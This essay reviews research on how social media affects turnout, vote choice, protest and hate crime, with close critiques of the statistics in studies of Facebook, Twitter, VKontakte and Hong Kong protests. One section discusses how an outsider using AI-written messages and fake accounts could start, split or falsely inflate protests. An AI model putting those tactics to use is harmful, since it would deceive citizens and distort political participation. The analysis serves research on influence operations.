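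In *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, Christopher Mann describes an experiment during the 2019 elections with Resistbot, a chatbot that people use to write to their elected officials. A reminder from the chatbot raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points, more than four times the effect of Facebook's 2010 message. The recipients had already chosen to use a political service, and the elections were low-profile, like the Michigan primary, with no president or Congress on the ballot.

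### Taking away the advertisements

In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (working paper 2025, journal version 2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues tested political advertising by removing it. For the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign, Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced political advertisements with other advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, including the control groups. Another group of Facebook users lost only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters.

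The political advertisements people normally saw were not mainly attempts to win over undecided voters. Of the presidential advertisements, 46 percent asked for donations and 26 percent tried to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had made up their minds, and Democrats and Republicans mostly saw their own party's advertisements. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week, but half saw about nine or fewer, and the top 1 percent saw at least 175.

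Removing them had no statistically significant effect on turnout, vote choice, opinions of the candidates or any other main outcome, after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. It changed voter registration by no more than about a percentage point. The bounds on turnout are wider than the article's text suggests. The text gives the largest turnout effect compatible with the data as 0.0069 "percentage points", but the supplementary tables from Allcott and colleagues record turnout as 0 or 1, so the figure is really 0.69 percentage points.

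The 0.69-point limit applies in only one direction. When all political advertisements disappeared from Facebook, self-reported turnout fell by 1.2 points (standard error 0.7), with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 2.6 points to a rise of about 0.2. Based on the survey results, the advertisements are unlikely to have reduced turnout much, but they could have raised it by as much as 2.6 points. In official voting records, which the researchers could match for only about half of the participants, turnout was instead 0.8 points higher (standard error 0.9) when Facebook users lost some or all political advertisements. Chance is the most likely explanation for the difference.

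These results can't rule out an effect as small as the 0.39 percentage points found for Facebook's election-day message. If about half of people vote, an experiment would need roughly 260,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Allcott and colleagues designed theirs to detect changes of about 1.5 points. They did show that political advertising on these platforms lacked the dramatic effects that some commentators feared.

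### Taking away the platform

Advertisements are a small part of what people see on social media. In a companion experiment, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave the platforms altogether. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a randomly chosen 27 percent $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to deactivate for one week. Both groups therefore went through the same process, but one was paid to stay off the platform five weeks longer.

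Leaving Facebook reduced an index of political participation by 0.167 standard deviations, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Leaving either platform did not significantly change turnout, and the confidence intervals rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. The researchers found no significant effect in official turnout records either. Similarly, in Facebook's 2010 experiment, the message increased clicks on the "I Voted" button much more than it increased voting.

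The result for vote choice is harder to interpret. The researchers scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, equivalent to 1.3 percent of participants switching from Trump to Biden. An effect of that size could decide a close election. The p-value was 0.015 before correcting for testing several outcomes and 0.076 after. The researchers had committed in advance to using the corrected value and a threshold of 0.05, so the result was not significant by their standard.

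One reason for caution is that leaving Facebook in the experiment barely changed opinions of Trump. A change that small would be expected to lower the vote score by only about 0.008. But about 20 percent of the control group reported voting differently from how they had said they would, so some people's votes were open to change.

The results of the companion experiments also seem to conflict. Leaving Facebook lowered the Trump vote score by 0.026, while removing only the advertisements aimed with campaign data raised it by 0.027, though that increase was not significant after correction. Both effects could be real, because about two-thirds of the partisan presidential advertisements on Facebook were Democratic, while the posts from users, pages and groups may have favoured Trump. However, removing all political advertisements should have had at least as large an effect as removing only the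 targeted ones, and it changed the score by just 0.005. The simplest explanation is chance variation around small effects, though the effect of leaving Facebook is too uncertain to dismiss.

### Why a platform could matter more than a campaign

When an experiment takes a few thousand people off Facebook, everyone around them can still use it. Their friends still talk about what they read there, journalists still report on what spreads there, and candidates still write speeches with it in mind. These effects reach both groups in the experiment, so comparing the groups can't show how an election would differ if the platform did not exist.

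Five weeks is also a short time. A person who has read political posts for ten years won't forget them after leaving Facebook in September, and most voters have chosen a side by then. If a platform changes minds a little each year, a short break near the end of a campaign would miss most of the effect. But longer or wider exposure does not necessarily have a larger effect, because opponents have time to respond, people get used to messages, and users who leave one platform find political content elsewhere. Facebook users in the deactivation experiment shifted about a quarter of the time they saved to Instagram, other social media and news apps.

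Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied this wider kind of effect in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (2024). Twitter first became popular at the 2007 South by Southwest festival in Texas, and counties that happened to have more early adopters at the festival had more Twitter users years later. Using this accident as an instrumental variable, the researchers estimate that a 10 percent increase in a county's Twitter users lowered Trump's vote share by about 0.2 percentage points in 2016 and 2020. They found little effect on congressional elections or earlier presidential elections. They suggest that Twitter's relatively liberal content turned some moderate voters against Trump.

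The estimate's main advantage over the deactivation experiment is that it compares whole counties over many years, so it includes the effects of conversations with neighbours, local news and anything else that followed from having more Twitter users nearby. But it requires a stronger assumption, that attendance at the festival affected later votes only through Twitter. Counties that sent early adopters might have been changing in other ways, for example by attracting young professionals who disliked Trump in particular. There was no effect in earlier elections, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

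If the estimate is right, a platform can measurably affect elections even when single campaigns on it do not. This effect came from who used Twitter and what they chose to write, and nobody at the company had to plan it. An outside persuader would find the users and their posts much harder to control than an advertising budget.

### What a vote costs

Even these small effects could matter, because a small number of votes can decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by about 43,000 votes combined in 2020, and without those states he would not have had an Electoral College majority. The useful question is therefore how much it costs to shift that many votes.

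In a study by Allcott and colleagues, the average Facebook user saw about $1.39 more advertising over six weeks for their own party's presidential candidate than for the other party's. Seeing the advertisements was associated with a gain of 0.020 net votes per user for that party, or about $70 per net vote (a change of one vote in the margin). The interval around this estimate includes no effect and excludes any cost below about $33 per net vote.

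They also converted earlier experiments on online advertising to the same scale. The table uses Facebook's 2020 price of about $25 per thousand impressions, so price differences do not affect the comparison.

| Election | Net votes per $1,000 | Standard error | Implied cost per net vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2020 (broad count of presidential advertisements) | 14 | 8 | $71 |
| US president, 2020 (narrow count) | 37 | 20 | $27 |
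| US state legislature, 2012 | 35 | 31 | $29 |
| Texas Republican primary, 2014 | 28 | 51 | $36 |
| Berlin state election, 2016 | 37 | 26 | $27 |
| Florida, US House, 2018 | −15 | 317 | None (estimate below zero) |
| Mexican municipal elections, 2018 | 920 | 566 | $1.09 |

None of these estimates is as much as two standard errors from zero, so the low costs per vote in the last column may not reflect any real effect. The Mexican estimate stands out, but its standard error is also very large. The Mexican advertisements gave voters in local elections information about incumbents' performance. Those voters may have had few other sources, so a new fact may have counted for more than it would in a presidential race.

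Other evidence suggests higher costs. Allcott and colleagues cite Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti's estimate of $170 per vote for television advertising. Acronym's campaign looks more expensive still. It spent about $2.68 per targeted voter, including those Facebook could not match. On the generous assumption that everyone would vote for the candidate they leaned towards, the changes in turnout among Biden leaners and Trump leaners gave Biden about 0.35 net votes per hundred people in those groups, at roughly $770 per vote. If only 65 percent of each group would vote the way they leaned, the cost rises to about $2,550. Both figures ignore people who switched sides, so the true cost could be lower, and both depend on a difference between the two groups' turnout changes that might be close to zero.

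At $70 to $2,550 a vote, 537 votes would cost about $38,000 to $1.4 million, and the 43,000 votes of 2020 would cost about $3 million to $110 million. A national campaign could afford even the higher sums. By contrast, Aggarwal and colleagues think it implausible that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook advertisements in 2016 changed turnout enough to affect the result.

These sums assume that the buyer knows in advance which states will be close and by how much. Nobody in September 2000 knew that Florida would come down to 537 votes. In a state with five million voters where the race looks even, the final margin could easily differ from the forecast by 3 percent of the vote, or 150,000 votes. If the forecast error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of that size, an extra 10,000 net votes raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50 to about 52.7 percent. At the television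 price, those votes cost $1.7 million. Campaigns may well find that worth paying, but the candidate would still have about a 47 percent chance of losing.

Both parties advertise, so the effects of their advertisements can partly cancel out. In the point estimates from Allcott and colleagues, seeing the advertisements was associated with a gain of 0.023 net votes for Biden among Democrats and 0.013 for Trump among Republicans. Since the sample was 60 percent Democratic, the overall gain for Biden would be only about 0.009 per person. Neither party's estimate is distinguishable from zero. But if both effects were real, each campaign could be getting good value for its money while the result of the election hardly changed. A party that stopped advertising on its own would then lose votes, even though an experiment that removed both parties' advertisements found almost nothing.

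Competition probably also makes each further vote more expensive. If a campaign's first $1 million gains 10,000 votes and each further million gains half as many as the one before, each vote costs $100 in the first million and $800 in the fourth. If two opposing campaigns each spend $4 million, their effects cancel out, and a fifth million gains either one 625 votes. Someone who starts persuading voters late in a presidential race, after both sides have spent heavily, pays the higher price. Votes may cost less in a local election or a party primary, where the same money may be the first that anyone has spent.

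The effect on the margin therefore depends on both how well a method works and how evenly the two sides can use it. Facebook showed its election-day messages to nearly all adult users, so the extra votes went to both parties. If it had shown the 2012 banner only to likely supporters of one party, about half the electorate, the banner would have directly added about 45,000 votes for that party, or 135,000 with the uncertain effect on friends. Facebook would have paid nothing for the space, and the other party could not have bought the same place at the top of the page.

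## How social networks lead to protest

Whether it is worth going to a protest depends on how many others will go, because a government can easily ignore one protester. A vote, by contrast, counts even if all the voter's friends stay at home.

If a protest wins fairer elections, everyone benefits, including people who stayed home, but only the protesters risk arrest. One more protester also hardly changes the chance of success, so a country can be full of people who want change and still have no protests. Social scientists call this the collective action problem.

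Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, distinguish two ways a social network could lead to protest. Through the information channel, people learn things that turn them against the government. This channel matters most where the state controls television and newspapers. Through the coordination channel, people who are already unhappy find out when and where to meet, see that others plan to go, and feel pressure from friends who have said they are going. The first channel is a form of persuasion and the second is mobilisation.

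A social network can make a government more popular and still increase protest against it, because it also makes organising easier. Suppose that 20,000 people in a city dislike the government and 2 percent of them, or 400 people, would protest. Friendly jokes about the president on a social network win over 1,000 of them, but the network makes it easier to organise, so 3 percent of the other 19,000 turn out. The protest grows to 570 people.

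### VKontakte and the Russian protests of 2011

VKontakte (VK) is a Russian social network similar to Facebook, and it had more users in Russia than Facebook did. After the parliamentary elections of 4 December 2011, videos of ballot-stuffing spread online, while most traditional media did not cover the fraud. People protested in cities across Russia the following weekend, in what became the country's largest political protest movement since the Soviet Union collapsed. Enikolopov and colleagues studied 625 cities with more than 20,000 inhabitants, excluding Moscow and Saint Petersburg.

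Comparing cities with many and few VK users could mislead, because the things that make people join a social network may also make them more or less likely to protest. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable from VK's early history. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. The first users were mostly students there, whom Durov invited through an online forum and approved one by one. The students told friends and relatives at home, so VK got an early start in the cities they came from.

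A city that always sends many students to Saint Petersburg probably differs from other cities in ways that affect protest. The researchers therefore counted the students from each city who were within two years of Durov's age, and controlled for the numbers who were a few years older or younger. If a city sent eight students in Durov's years but only four before and four after, the extra four are probably due to chance. The real numbers were similarly small, with fewer than 40 students from nearly every city.

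Cities with 10 percent more students in Durov's group had about 1.3 percent more VK users by the summer of 2011, while the numbers of older and younger students had no clear effect on VK use. Cities with more students in Durov's group were also more likely to have a protest on 10 or 11 December. Dividing the effect on protests by the effect on VK use gives an estimate of how VK use affected protests, provided that these students affected protests only through VK.

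By this method, 10 percent more VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points. The article's abstract gives the figure as "4.6%", but the text and tables show that it means percentage points. According to the tables, 13.4 percent of the cities had a protest, so 4.6 points is an increase of about a third, whereas a 4.6 percent increase would be only 0.6 points. (The tables imply about 84 cities with protests, although the text gives 133 for the same weekend.) The 95 percent interval runs from 1.8 to 17.7 points, so the effect's order of magnitude is uncertain. A simple comparison of cities, without the instrument, gives 0.6 points. Enikolopov and colleagues suggest that people inclined to join VK may be less likely to protest, which would hide much of the effect in a simple comparison.

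They also estimate that 10 percent more users led to 19 percent more protesters, or about 50 extra protesters for every 1,000 extra users in an average city. To include cities with no protest, they used the logarithm of the number of protesters plus one, and on that scale, going from zero to a few hundred protesters is a very large increase. The averages in the tables imply that a typical protest had around 320 people. If every additional protest had been that size, the higher chance of a protest would by itself have produced an increase of about 27 percent. Most of the 19 percent therefore probably comes from protests in cities that would otherwise have had none, and the estimate doesn't show that existing protests grew by a fifth.

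The researchers ran several placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. VK use in 2011 did not predict which cities had protested in the last years of the Soviet Union, in the labour disputes of 1997–2002 or over social policy in 2005, although some of these estimates were too imprecise to be very reassuring. Of 39 tests on election results from before VK existed, only one was significant at the 5 percent level, about what chance would produce. The researchers also tested whether students from 62 other universities predicted VK use as well as those from Saint Petersburg State University did. Only four universities did better, and two of them were in the same city, where students could have heard about VK early.

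### What the correction changed

*Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023) corrects a coding mistake found when one of the researchers returned to the data for a new project. The mistake had cut off the coordinates of 58 cities, so the original analysis controlled for the wrong distances from those cities to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. When the researchers put in the correct straight-line distances, the instrument stopped working. They then switched to driving distances, which brought the original results back.

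| | Original article | Correct straight-line distances | Driving distances (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra VK users for 10% more students in Durov's group | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Strength of the instrument (effective F-statistic; 10 is a common minimum) | 11.0 | 0.7 | 14.4 |
| Effect of 10% more VK users on the chance of a protest | 4.6 pp | 20.6 pp | 4.3 pp |
| 95% interval | 1.8 to 17.7 pp | No limits found | 1.6 to 11.6 pp |
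| Effect of 10% more VK users on the number of protesters | 19% | 76% | 18% |

The estimate in the middle column is huge and meaningless because the instrument is weak. The link between Durov's fellow students and protests hardly changed, but their link to VK use almost disappeared, and the estimate is the first link divided by the second.

Enikolopov and colleagues regard this as a technical problem. Most Russian cities far from Moscow are also far from Saint Petersburg, so the two correct distances have a correlation of 0.98, and a regression can't easily separate their effects. Using only one of the distances, or adding random noise to one of them, largely restored the original results. The researchers prefer driving distances because air travel in Russia was poor at the time and students probably went by road.

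This explanation is plausible but incomplete. When two controls are hard to tell apart, their estimates are normally imprecise, but here the effects of both distances on VK use were estimated precisely. The estimate for the instrument did not become less precise either, but it shrank by almost four fifths. This would also happen if being nearer to Saint Petersburg than to Moscow gave a city both more VK users and more students in Durov's group. Adding noise would then restore the original result by hiding the difference between the distances. However, the instrument stays strong with driving distances, which also account for how near a city is to Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and this supports the original finding. The link between Durov's fellow students and protests in their home towns therefore looks solid, but the size of VK's role in it is less certain than the original article suggested.

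### Anger or coordination?

VK seems to have increased support for the government in cities where more people used it, which suggests that it didn't lead to protest by making people angry. The evidence comes from a large opinion poll in October and November 2011, just before the elections. With the corrected distances, 10 percent more VK users raised the share of people who said the government was doing well and improving by about 2.5 percentage points, and the share who planned to vote for the ruling party, United Russia, by 2.3 points. The party's official vote share also rose, by an estimated 1.9 points, though the lower end of the interval is barely above zero. In an analysis of VK posts from before the elections, most of those about the country's leaders were neutral, and many were jokes and funny stories.

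The poll also asked people whether they might take part in a protest. The original article reported that a 10 percent increase in VK users lowered the share who said yes by 2.7 percentage points, and treated this as evidence that VK had made people less willing to protest. After the correction, the fall is 1.6 points and could easily be due to chance. Even with the correction, the poll answers did not predict that protests would be more common where more people used VK.

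But the poll took place before the fraud. VK could have spread news of it and made people furious in the six days between the election and the first big protests, and no survey would have recorded this. VK users did know more about Golos, the leading Russian election-monitoring organisation. Enikolopov and colleagues reply that the protesters made general political demands, and that VK use was still associated with more votes for the government in 2016. After the correction, the 95 percent interval for 2016 includes zero, which weakens this reply. There is good evidence that VK had not made people more hostile to the government before the elections, but it can't rule out that anger over the fraud contributed to the protests.

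The direct evidence for coordination comes from several weaker findings. Of the 133 cities that the researchers list as having protests, 87 had VK groups or events for organising them. In an online survey of protesters, 67 percent said they had learned about upcoming protests from VK. The security service asked Durov to block protest groups, some of which had more than 30,000 subscribers, but he refused.

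VK also had a larger effect on protests in larger cities, where organising a crowd is harder, but its effect on votes was no larger there. The evidence that the effect on protests grows with city size is modest (p = 0.093).

One test compares cities by how their users were split between VK and Facebook. News of the fraud was available on both networks, so the split should not have affected protest if information was bringing people out. If coordination mattered, a more even split should have reduced protest, because people on different networks can't easily organise together. The researchers measured the split as the chance that two random users belong to different networks, which is 0.5 if the networks are equally large and 0.18 if one has nine times as many users as the other. In cities of more than 100,000 people, an increase of 0.13 in this measure was associated with 37 percent fewer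 protesters and a 7.5 percentage point lower chance of protest. The researchers had no instrument for the split, and they warn against reading this as cause and effect, since cities where Facebook had caught on may have been different in other ways.

VK use was related to protests only above a threshold of between 23,000 and 30,000 users, or about a quarter of a city's population. One would expect such a threshold if people protest only when enough others do. However, the graph that shows it most clearly does not adjust for other differences between cities, and cities with many VK users also tend to be large.

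### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

The Russian study can't show which part of coordination mattered. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Protests as Strategic Games* that studies of this kind combine the effects of learning where to go, what state the country is in and how many others will turn out. They designed an experiment, run before Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016, to isolate the last of these effects.

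A week before the march, researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go, and how many of the study's other participants they thought were planning to go. About 17 percent said they would go or probably would. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students this figure. Students who had guessed too low then raised their expectations of turnout, and those who had guessed too high lowered theirs.

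Students who learned that more people were planning to join the march than they had expected became less likely to go themselves, while those who learned that fewer were planning to go became more likely to. A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain this, since a figure that made the march look popular should then have encouraged students to go.

Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible reasons why students may be less likely to march when they expect a larger turnout. If the march will be large enough anyway, they can enjoy its benefits without spending a hot day in the street. Students also believed that the government was more likely to crack down on a larger march. Finally, joining a small march is a stronger sign of commitment. In keeping with this last reason, among the students who marched, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they expected had friends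 with more extreme views.

Only 3 percent of the 1,234 students who completed the study, about 37 people, said afterwards that they had marched, so the result depends on very few people's decisions. This also means fewer than one in five of those who planned to go went. A well-known bookseller who was due to lead the march pulled out that morning after threats, which may have kept people away.

The result may not hold everywhere. Cantoni and colleagues expect it to hold mainly in long-running movements under governments that allow some freedom, where there will be another march next year. When a single protest will either bring down a dictator or end in defeat, people may be much more willing to join if they expect a large crowd. The Russian protests of December 2011 probably fell between these two cases.

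A follow-up experiment at the same university tested whether attending one march makes people more likely to attend another. Researchers paid randomly chosen students to attend a later march, on the pretext of helping to estimate the size of the crowd, and varied how many of their coursemates received the same offer. The offer made students more likely to attend the following year's march, but only if many of their coursemates had also received it. Attending once seems to have created a habit only when people could share the experience with others they knew, perhaps because they made friends at the march or expected to see the same people at the next one.

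### Evidence from other countries

The Russian government did not expect the 2011 protests and had made no serious attempt to control social media. In *Social media and protest participation*, a later summary of their work, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova warn that a government that knows what social networks can do may censor posts about collective action or flood the network with its own material. More protest also does not necessarily bring political change. The Russian movement declined after May 2012 without any tangible achievements. Cities with more VK users received less federal money from 2012 onwards, which the researchers interpret as punishment.

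Studies outside Russia also found that communication technology increased protest. Manacorda and Tesei found that the spread of mobile phone coverage across Africa increased protest mainly during economic downturns, when people already had a reason to be angry. Fergusson and Molina found that after Facebook added a language, protests increased in places where people spoke it. Both studies cover far more countries than the Russian one but give less detail about what people did with the technology.

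In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube. Young people were already angry about corruption and about politicians' children showing off their wealth online. On 8 September they protested in Kathmandu and other cities, and police killed at least 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Within days, protesters were using the chat platform Discord to debate who should lead an interim government. The former chief justice they favoured took office on 12 September.

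These events can't show what social media caused, because people were partly protesting against the ban itself. They do show that blocking the main platforms need not stop people from organising, and may give them another reason to do so. The Discord discussions also suggest that strangers can coordinate, since most participants did not know each other and could not easily check who else was taking part.

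### What a stranger can fake

An outsider who wants to cause a protest can use AI to write any number of messages and run any number of accounts, but cannot easily supply people's actual friends. How much this limit matters depends on which part of coordinating a protest is involved.

A stranger can announce a protest's time and place as well as a friend can, and most protest groups on VK were open to anyone with an account. Foreign operators have staged real rallies in this way. Disrupting a protest may be even easier than starting one, for example by announcing three different meeting points or dividing supporters among rival groups. If the association between split networks and smaller protests in Russia is causal, an operator could reduce turnout without changing anyone's opinion.

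Fake accounts can also mislead people about turnout, and a very small deception could in theory have a very large effect. In a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each person joins a crowd once a certain number of others have joined. Suppose one person in a group of 100 will act alone, two will act once two others have, one will act once three have, and so on up to one person who waits for 99. The first person acts and nobody follows, because nobody is willing to be second. But if a fake account poses as a second participant, the two people waiting for two others join, then the person waiting for three, and so on until all 100 take part. The real crowd is then large enough to sustain itself without the fake account.

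Real crowds are rarely so finely balanced, and an operator would not know which ones are. People would also have to believe the fake turnout figure. The students in Hong Kong adjusted their expectations after researchers who had surveyed their classmates gave them a true figure, and people have less reason to trust an unknown account that claims 10,000 people are coming. If they did believe it, the Hong Kong result suggests that some supporters could decide to stay at home.

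Social pressure is much harder to fake because, as with the Michigan letters, it depends on real neighbours or friends finding out what someone did. A fake account can call someone a coward for staying home, but it cannot see whether they did. The follow-up experiment in Hong Kong suggests that continued participation also depends on people one knows. An operator might therefore draw a crowd to one protest but find it much harder to build a movement. The operator could instead persuade a few real people to invite their friends, which requires far fewer successful conversations than reaching every protester directly but leaves the operator with little control over what happens next.

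The company that runs a social network avoids this difficulty because people's real friends already use its platform, and it decides which of their posts people see. It could show users the posts of friends who announce they are going to one protest and hide those of friends going to another. Every message would be genuine, so users who checked with their friends would find nothing wrong.

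## Whether social media causes violence

A social network that helps people gather for a protest could also help them attack a refugee shelter. Such crimes are so rare and serious that they are hard to study with experiments or surveys, so the evidence comes from crime records and from chance events that changed who was online. The most discussed study is about Germany, where more than a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016.

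### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, tested whether anti-refugee Facebook posts led to more attacks in places where more people were likely to see the posts. The effect sizes in this version differ from those in the 2021 journal version.

"Hate crime" in this study includes much besides violence against people. Two German organisations that support refugees and oppose racism recorded 3,335 incidents in 4,466 municipalities between January 2015 and February 2017. Two-thirds (2,226) were property damage, including graffiti. The rest were 534 assaults, 339 incidents at demonstrations, 225 arson attacks and 11 suspected cases.

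Müller and Schwarz measured anti-refugee feeling on Facebook using the page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other German party. For each week, they counted the posts on the page that contained the German word for refugee. The count averaged 84 and ranged from 2 to 259. They also counted how many people in each municipality had posted, commented or liked something on the page, using the places of residence given on their profiles. They could locate 39,632 of the page's 93,806 active users this way.

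The analysis multiplies the two measures:

attacks per refugee = β × (local AfD page users per inhabitant × refugee posts that week) + town effect + week effect + other factors

The town effect controls for anything permanent about a place, such as a long-established neo-Nazi scene. The week effect controls for anything that affected the whole country equally in a given week. If β is positive, attacks rise more in towns with many AfD page users than in towns with few when refugee posts increase nationally. A single town has little influence on the national number of posts, so local attacks prompting more posts can't explain much of the link.

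β was positive. Consider two cities such as Bochum and Hanover, which differ by about one standard deviation in AfD page users. When posts went from one standard deviation below average to one above, attacks rose more in the city with more users, and the extra rise was equal to 35 percent of the average attack rate. A standard deviation here is only about three users per 10,000 inhabitants, or five people in a town of average size. They stand in for a larger number who read the page without posting or who hid where they live.

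News events could explain this pattern instead. In January 2016, news of sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve set off a surge in both posts and attacks. A town with many far-right activists might have had more attacks after the news even if nobody there used Facebook. Müller and Schwarz found that the AfD's share of the vote did not predict a larger rise in attacks once they accounted for users of the party's Facebook page. Their main estimate of β already allowed for seven local characteristics, and adding 22 more, including votes for a neo-Nazi party, lowered it by about a quarter. Posts on the AfD page about Muslims, Jews or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. The link between posts about refugees and attacks was weaker in weeks when Brexit, Donald Trump's election or a football championship dominated the news.

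These checks suggest that far-right attention to refugees was connected to the attacks. But refugees were also a major topic in newspapers and conversations in the weeks when they were a major topic on Facebook, and activists may follow the news more closely than ordinary AfD voters do.

Müller and Schwarz also report that violent crimes accounted for the whole link, because the result for demonstrations was not statistically significant. But relative to how common each type of incident was, the estimate for demonstrations was about as large as the one for property damage, though less precise.

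### What happened during outages

An outage cuts people off from Facebook without changing the town or the national news. If Facebook contributes to attacks, the link between posts and attacks should weaken during outages. Müller and Schwarz used users' complaints to a German technology website to identify 313 cases in which a municipality had severe internet problems in a given week, counting only problems that lasted at least a day. They also used press reports to identify eight major Facebook failures that affected the whole country. Local activity on the AfD page fell during the internet outages, which suggests that people did not simply switch to their phones.

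| | Internet outages | Facebook outages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in outage weeks, compared with the average | 70% lower | 40% lower |
| Usual link between attacks and users × posts (β) | 0.369 | 0.398 |
| Change in that link during an outage (standard error) | −2.037 (0.825) | −0.327 (0.185) |
| Randomly placed imaginary outages with a weaker result | 97% | 95% |

Müller and Schwarz conclude that outages eliminated the link. We would expect this if Facebook contributed to the attacks, but the numbers behind their conclusion are fragile.

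The result for internet outages probably depends on one or two attacks. The average municipality had 0.0067 attacks a week, so 313 outage weeks would normally contain about two attacks, and a 70 percent fall would mean about one and a half fewer. The researchers chose the outages with the most complaints per inhabitant, which probably favoured small places where attacks were even rarer. They found similar results with a broader measure covering more than 1,200 outage weeks, but at the average rate these would contain only about eight attacks.

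The size of the change is also hard to believe. Müller and Schwarz suggest that the estimate is so large because outages cut users off from Facebook completely, but that should only reduce β from 0.369 to zero. β fell by more than five times that amount, so during outages, having more AfD page users and more posts was associated with fewer attacks. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from −3.7 to −0.4, so the true change could be close to the fall of 0.369 expected from a complete cut.

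Facebook outages usually last hours, but the attack figures are weekly, so an outage would have to prevent every attack for almost three days to reduce a week's attacks by 40 percent. It is more likely that the eight outages happened in quieter weeks, which would explain much of the fall. Comparing towns within the same week avoids this problem. In that comparison, the link was about four-fifths weaker during outages, but the 95 percent interval just barely includes no change.

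To test whether chance could explain their results, Müller and Schwarz placed imaginary outages at random 500 times. Between 3 and 5 percent of these placements produced a result at least as strong as the real one, so chance is an unlikely but far from impossible explanation.

An early draft of the paper became famous in August 2018, when the *New York Times* reported that attacks rose by about 50 percent wherever Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. Nieman Lab's *Is there really data that heavy Facebook use caused…erm, is correlated with* (2018) describes how academics then argued over the study and the newspaper's account of it. They disputed the measure of general Facebook use, which counted people active on Nutella's German page. The researchers could locate only 21,915 of them, or about five per municipality. The 2019 version relies mainly on AfD page users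 and finds similar results using Nutella fans, which is modest evidence that the AfD measure does not merely show where far-right activists live.

The 50 percent figure compares towns with one another, so it doesn't measure how many attacks Facebook contributed to nationally. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* quotes a more useful figure from the same *Times* article. The researchers estimated that the effect accounted for a tenth of all anti-refugee violence. A tenth of the recorded incidents would be about 330 over two years.

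Müller and Schwarz describe social media as spreading hatred that has other sources, and do not claim that it creates attacks "out of thin air". Their data don't show whether any attacker had a Facebook account or what the attacker had read, so the study can't connect a particular post to a particular attack. At most, it can show that attacks rose more in places with more far-right Facebook users, and that part of this rise depended on access to Facebook.

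It also does not show what people were doing on Facebook. In Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that if outages did reduce attacks, the likely reason was that people used Facebook to organise them, as they might once have used the telephone. Cowen found it hard to believe that racist feelings would fade because thugs had lost access to a website for a few days.

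### Twitter and anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States

In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, Müller and Schwarz (2023) studied Twitter and anti-Muslim hate crimes during Trump's rise. As in their study of elections with Thomas Fujiwara, they used the 2007 South by Southwest festival, whose visitors happened to give some counties an early start on Twitter. Anti-Muslim hate crimes increased more in counties with more Twitter users after the 2016 presidential primaries began. In the days after Trump tweeted about Muslims, his followers posted more xenophobic tweets, cable news mentioned Muslims more often, and hate crimes rose.

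The timing supports a role for Twitter. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, counties with more Twitter use did not have more anti-Muslim hate crimes before 2015. During and after Trump's campaign, counties with Twitter use one standard deviation higher had 7 percent more of these crimes a year. If counties with more Twitter use had always been quicker to report hate crimes, the gap should have appeared earlier. The daily pattern in Trump's tweets is weaker evidence, because a single event, such as a terrorist attack abroad, could prompt a tweet, a television report and an assault in the same week.

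Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the main result, which they give as a 32 percent rise in hate crimes per standard deviation of Twitter use. The 7 percent figure probably comes from a simple comparison of counties and the 32 percent from the festival instrument. In the study of Russian protests, the instrument also made the estimated effect of VKontakte several times larger. Akhtar and colleagues found that the link was weaker when they weighted counties by population, and much stronger in urban areas. Their work shows that the calculations are sound, but they did not collect new crime data, so it doesn't show whether the pattern would appear elsewhere.

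The two studies that use the festival suggest, surprisingly, that Twitter lowered Trump's share of the vote in the same counties where it increased hate crimes against Muslims. Both effects could be real if Twitter turned moderate voters against Trump while encouraging a few hundred people who already hated Muslims to commit such crimes. A less alarming explanation is that people in counties that turned against Trump also became more willing to report hate crimes, or more likely to recognise them.

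### New views, encouragement or accomplices?

A platform could lead to an attack in at least three ways. It could persuade people to hate a group, show people who already hate the group that others feel the same, or help people who are ready to attack find one another. An AI system that writes persuasive text would mainly help with the first.

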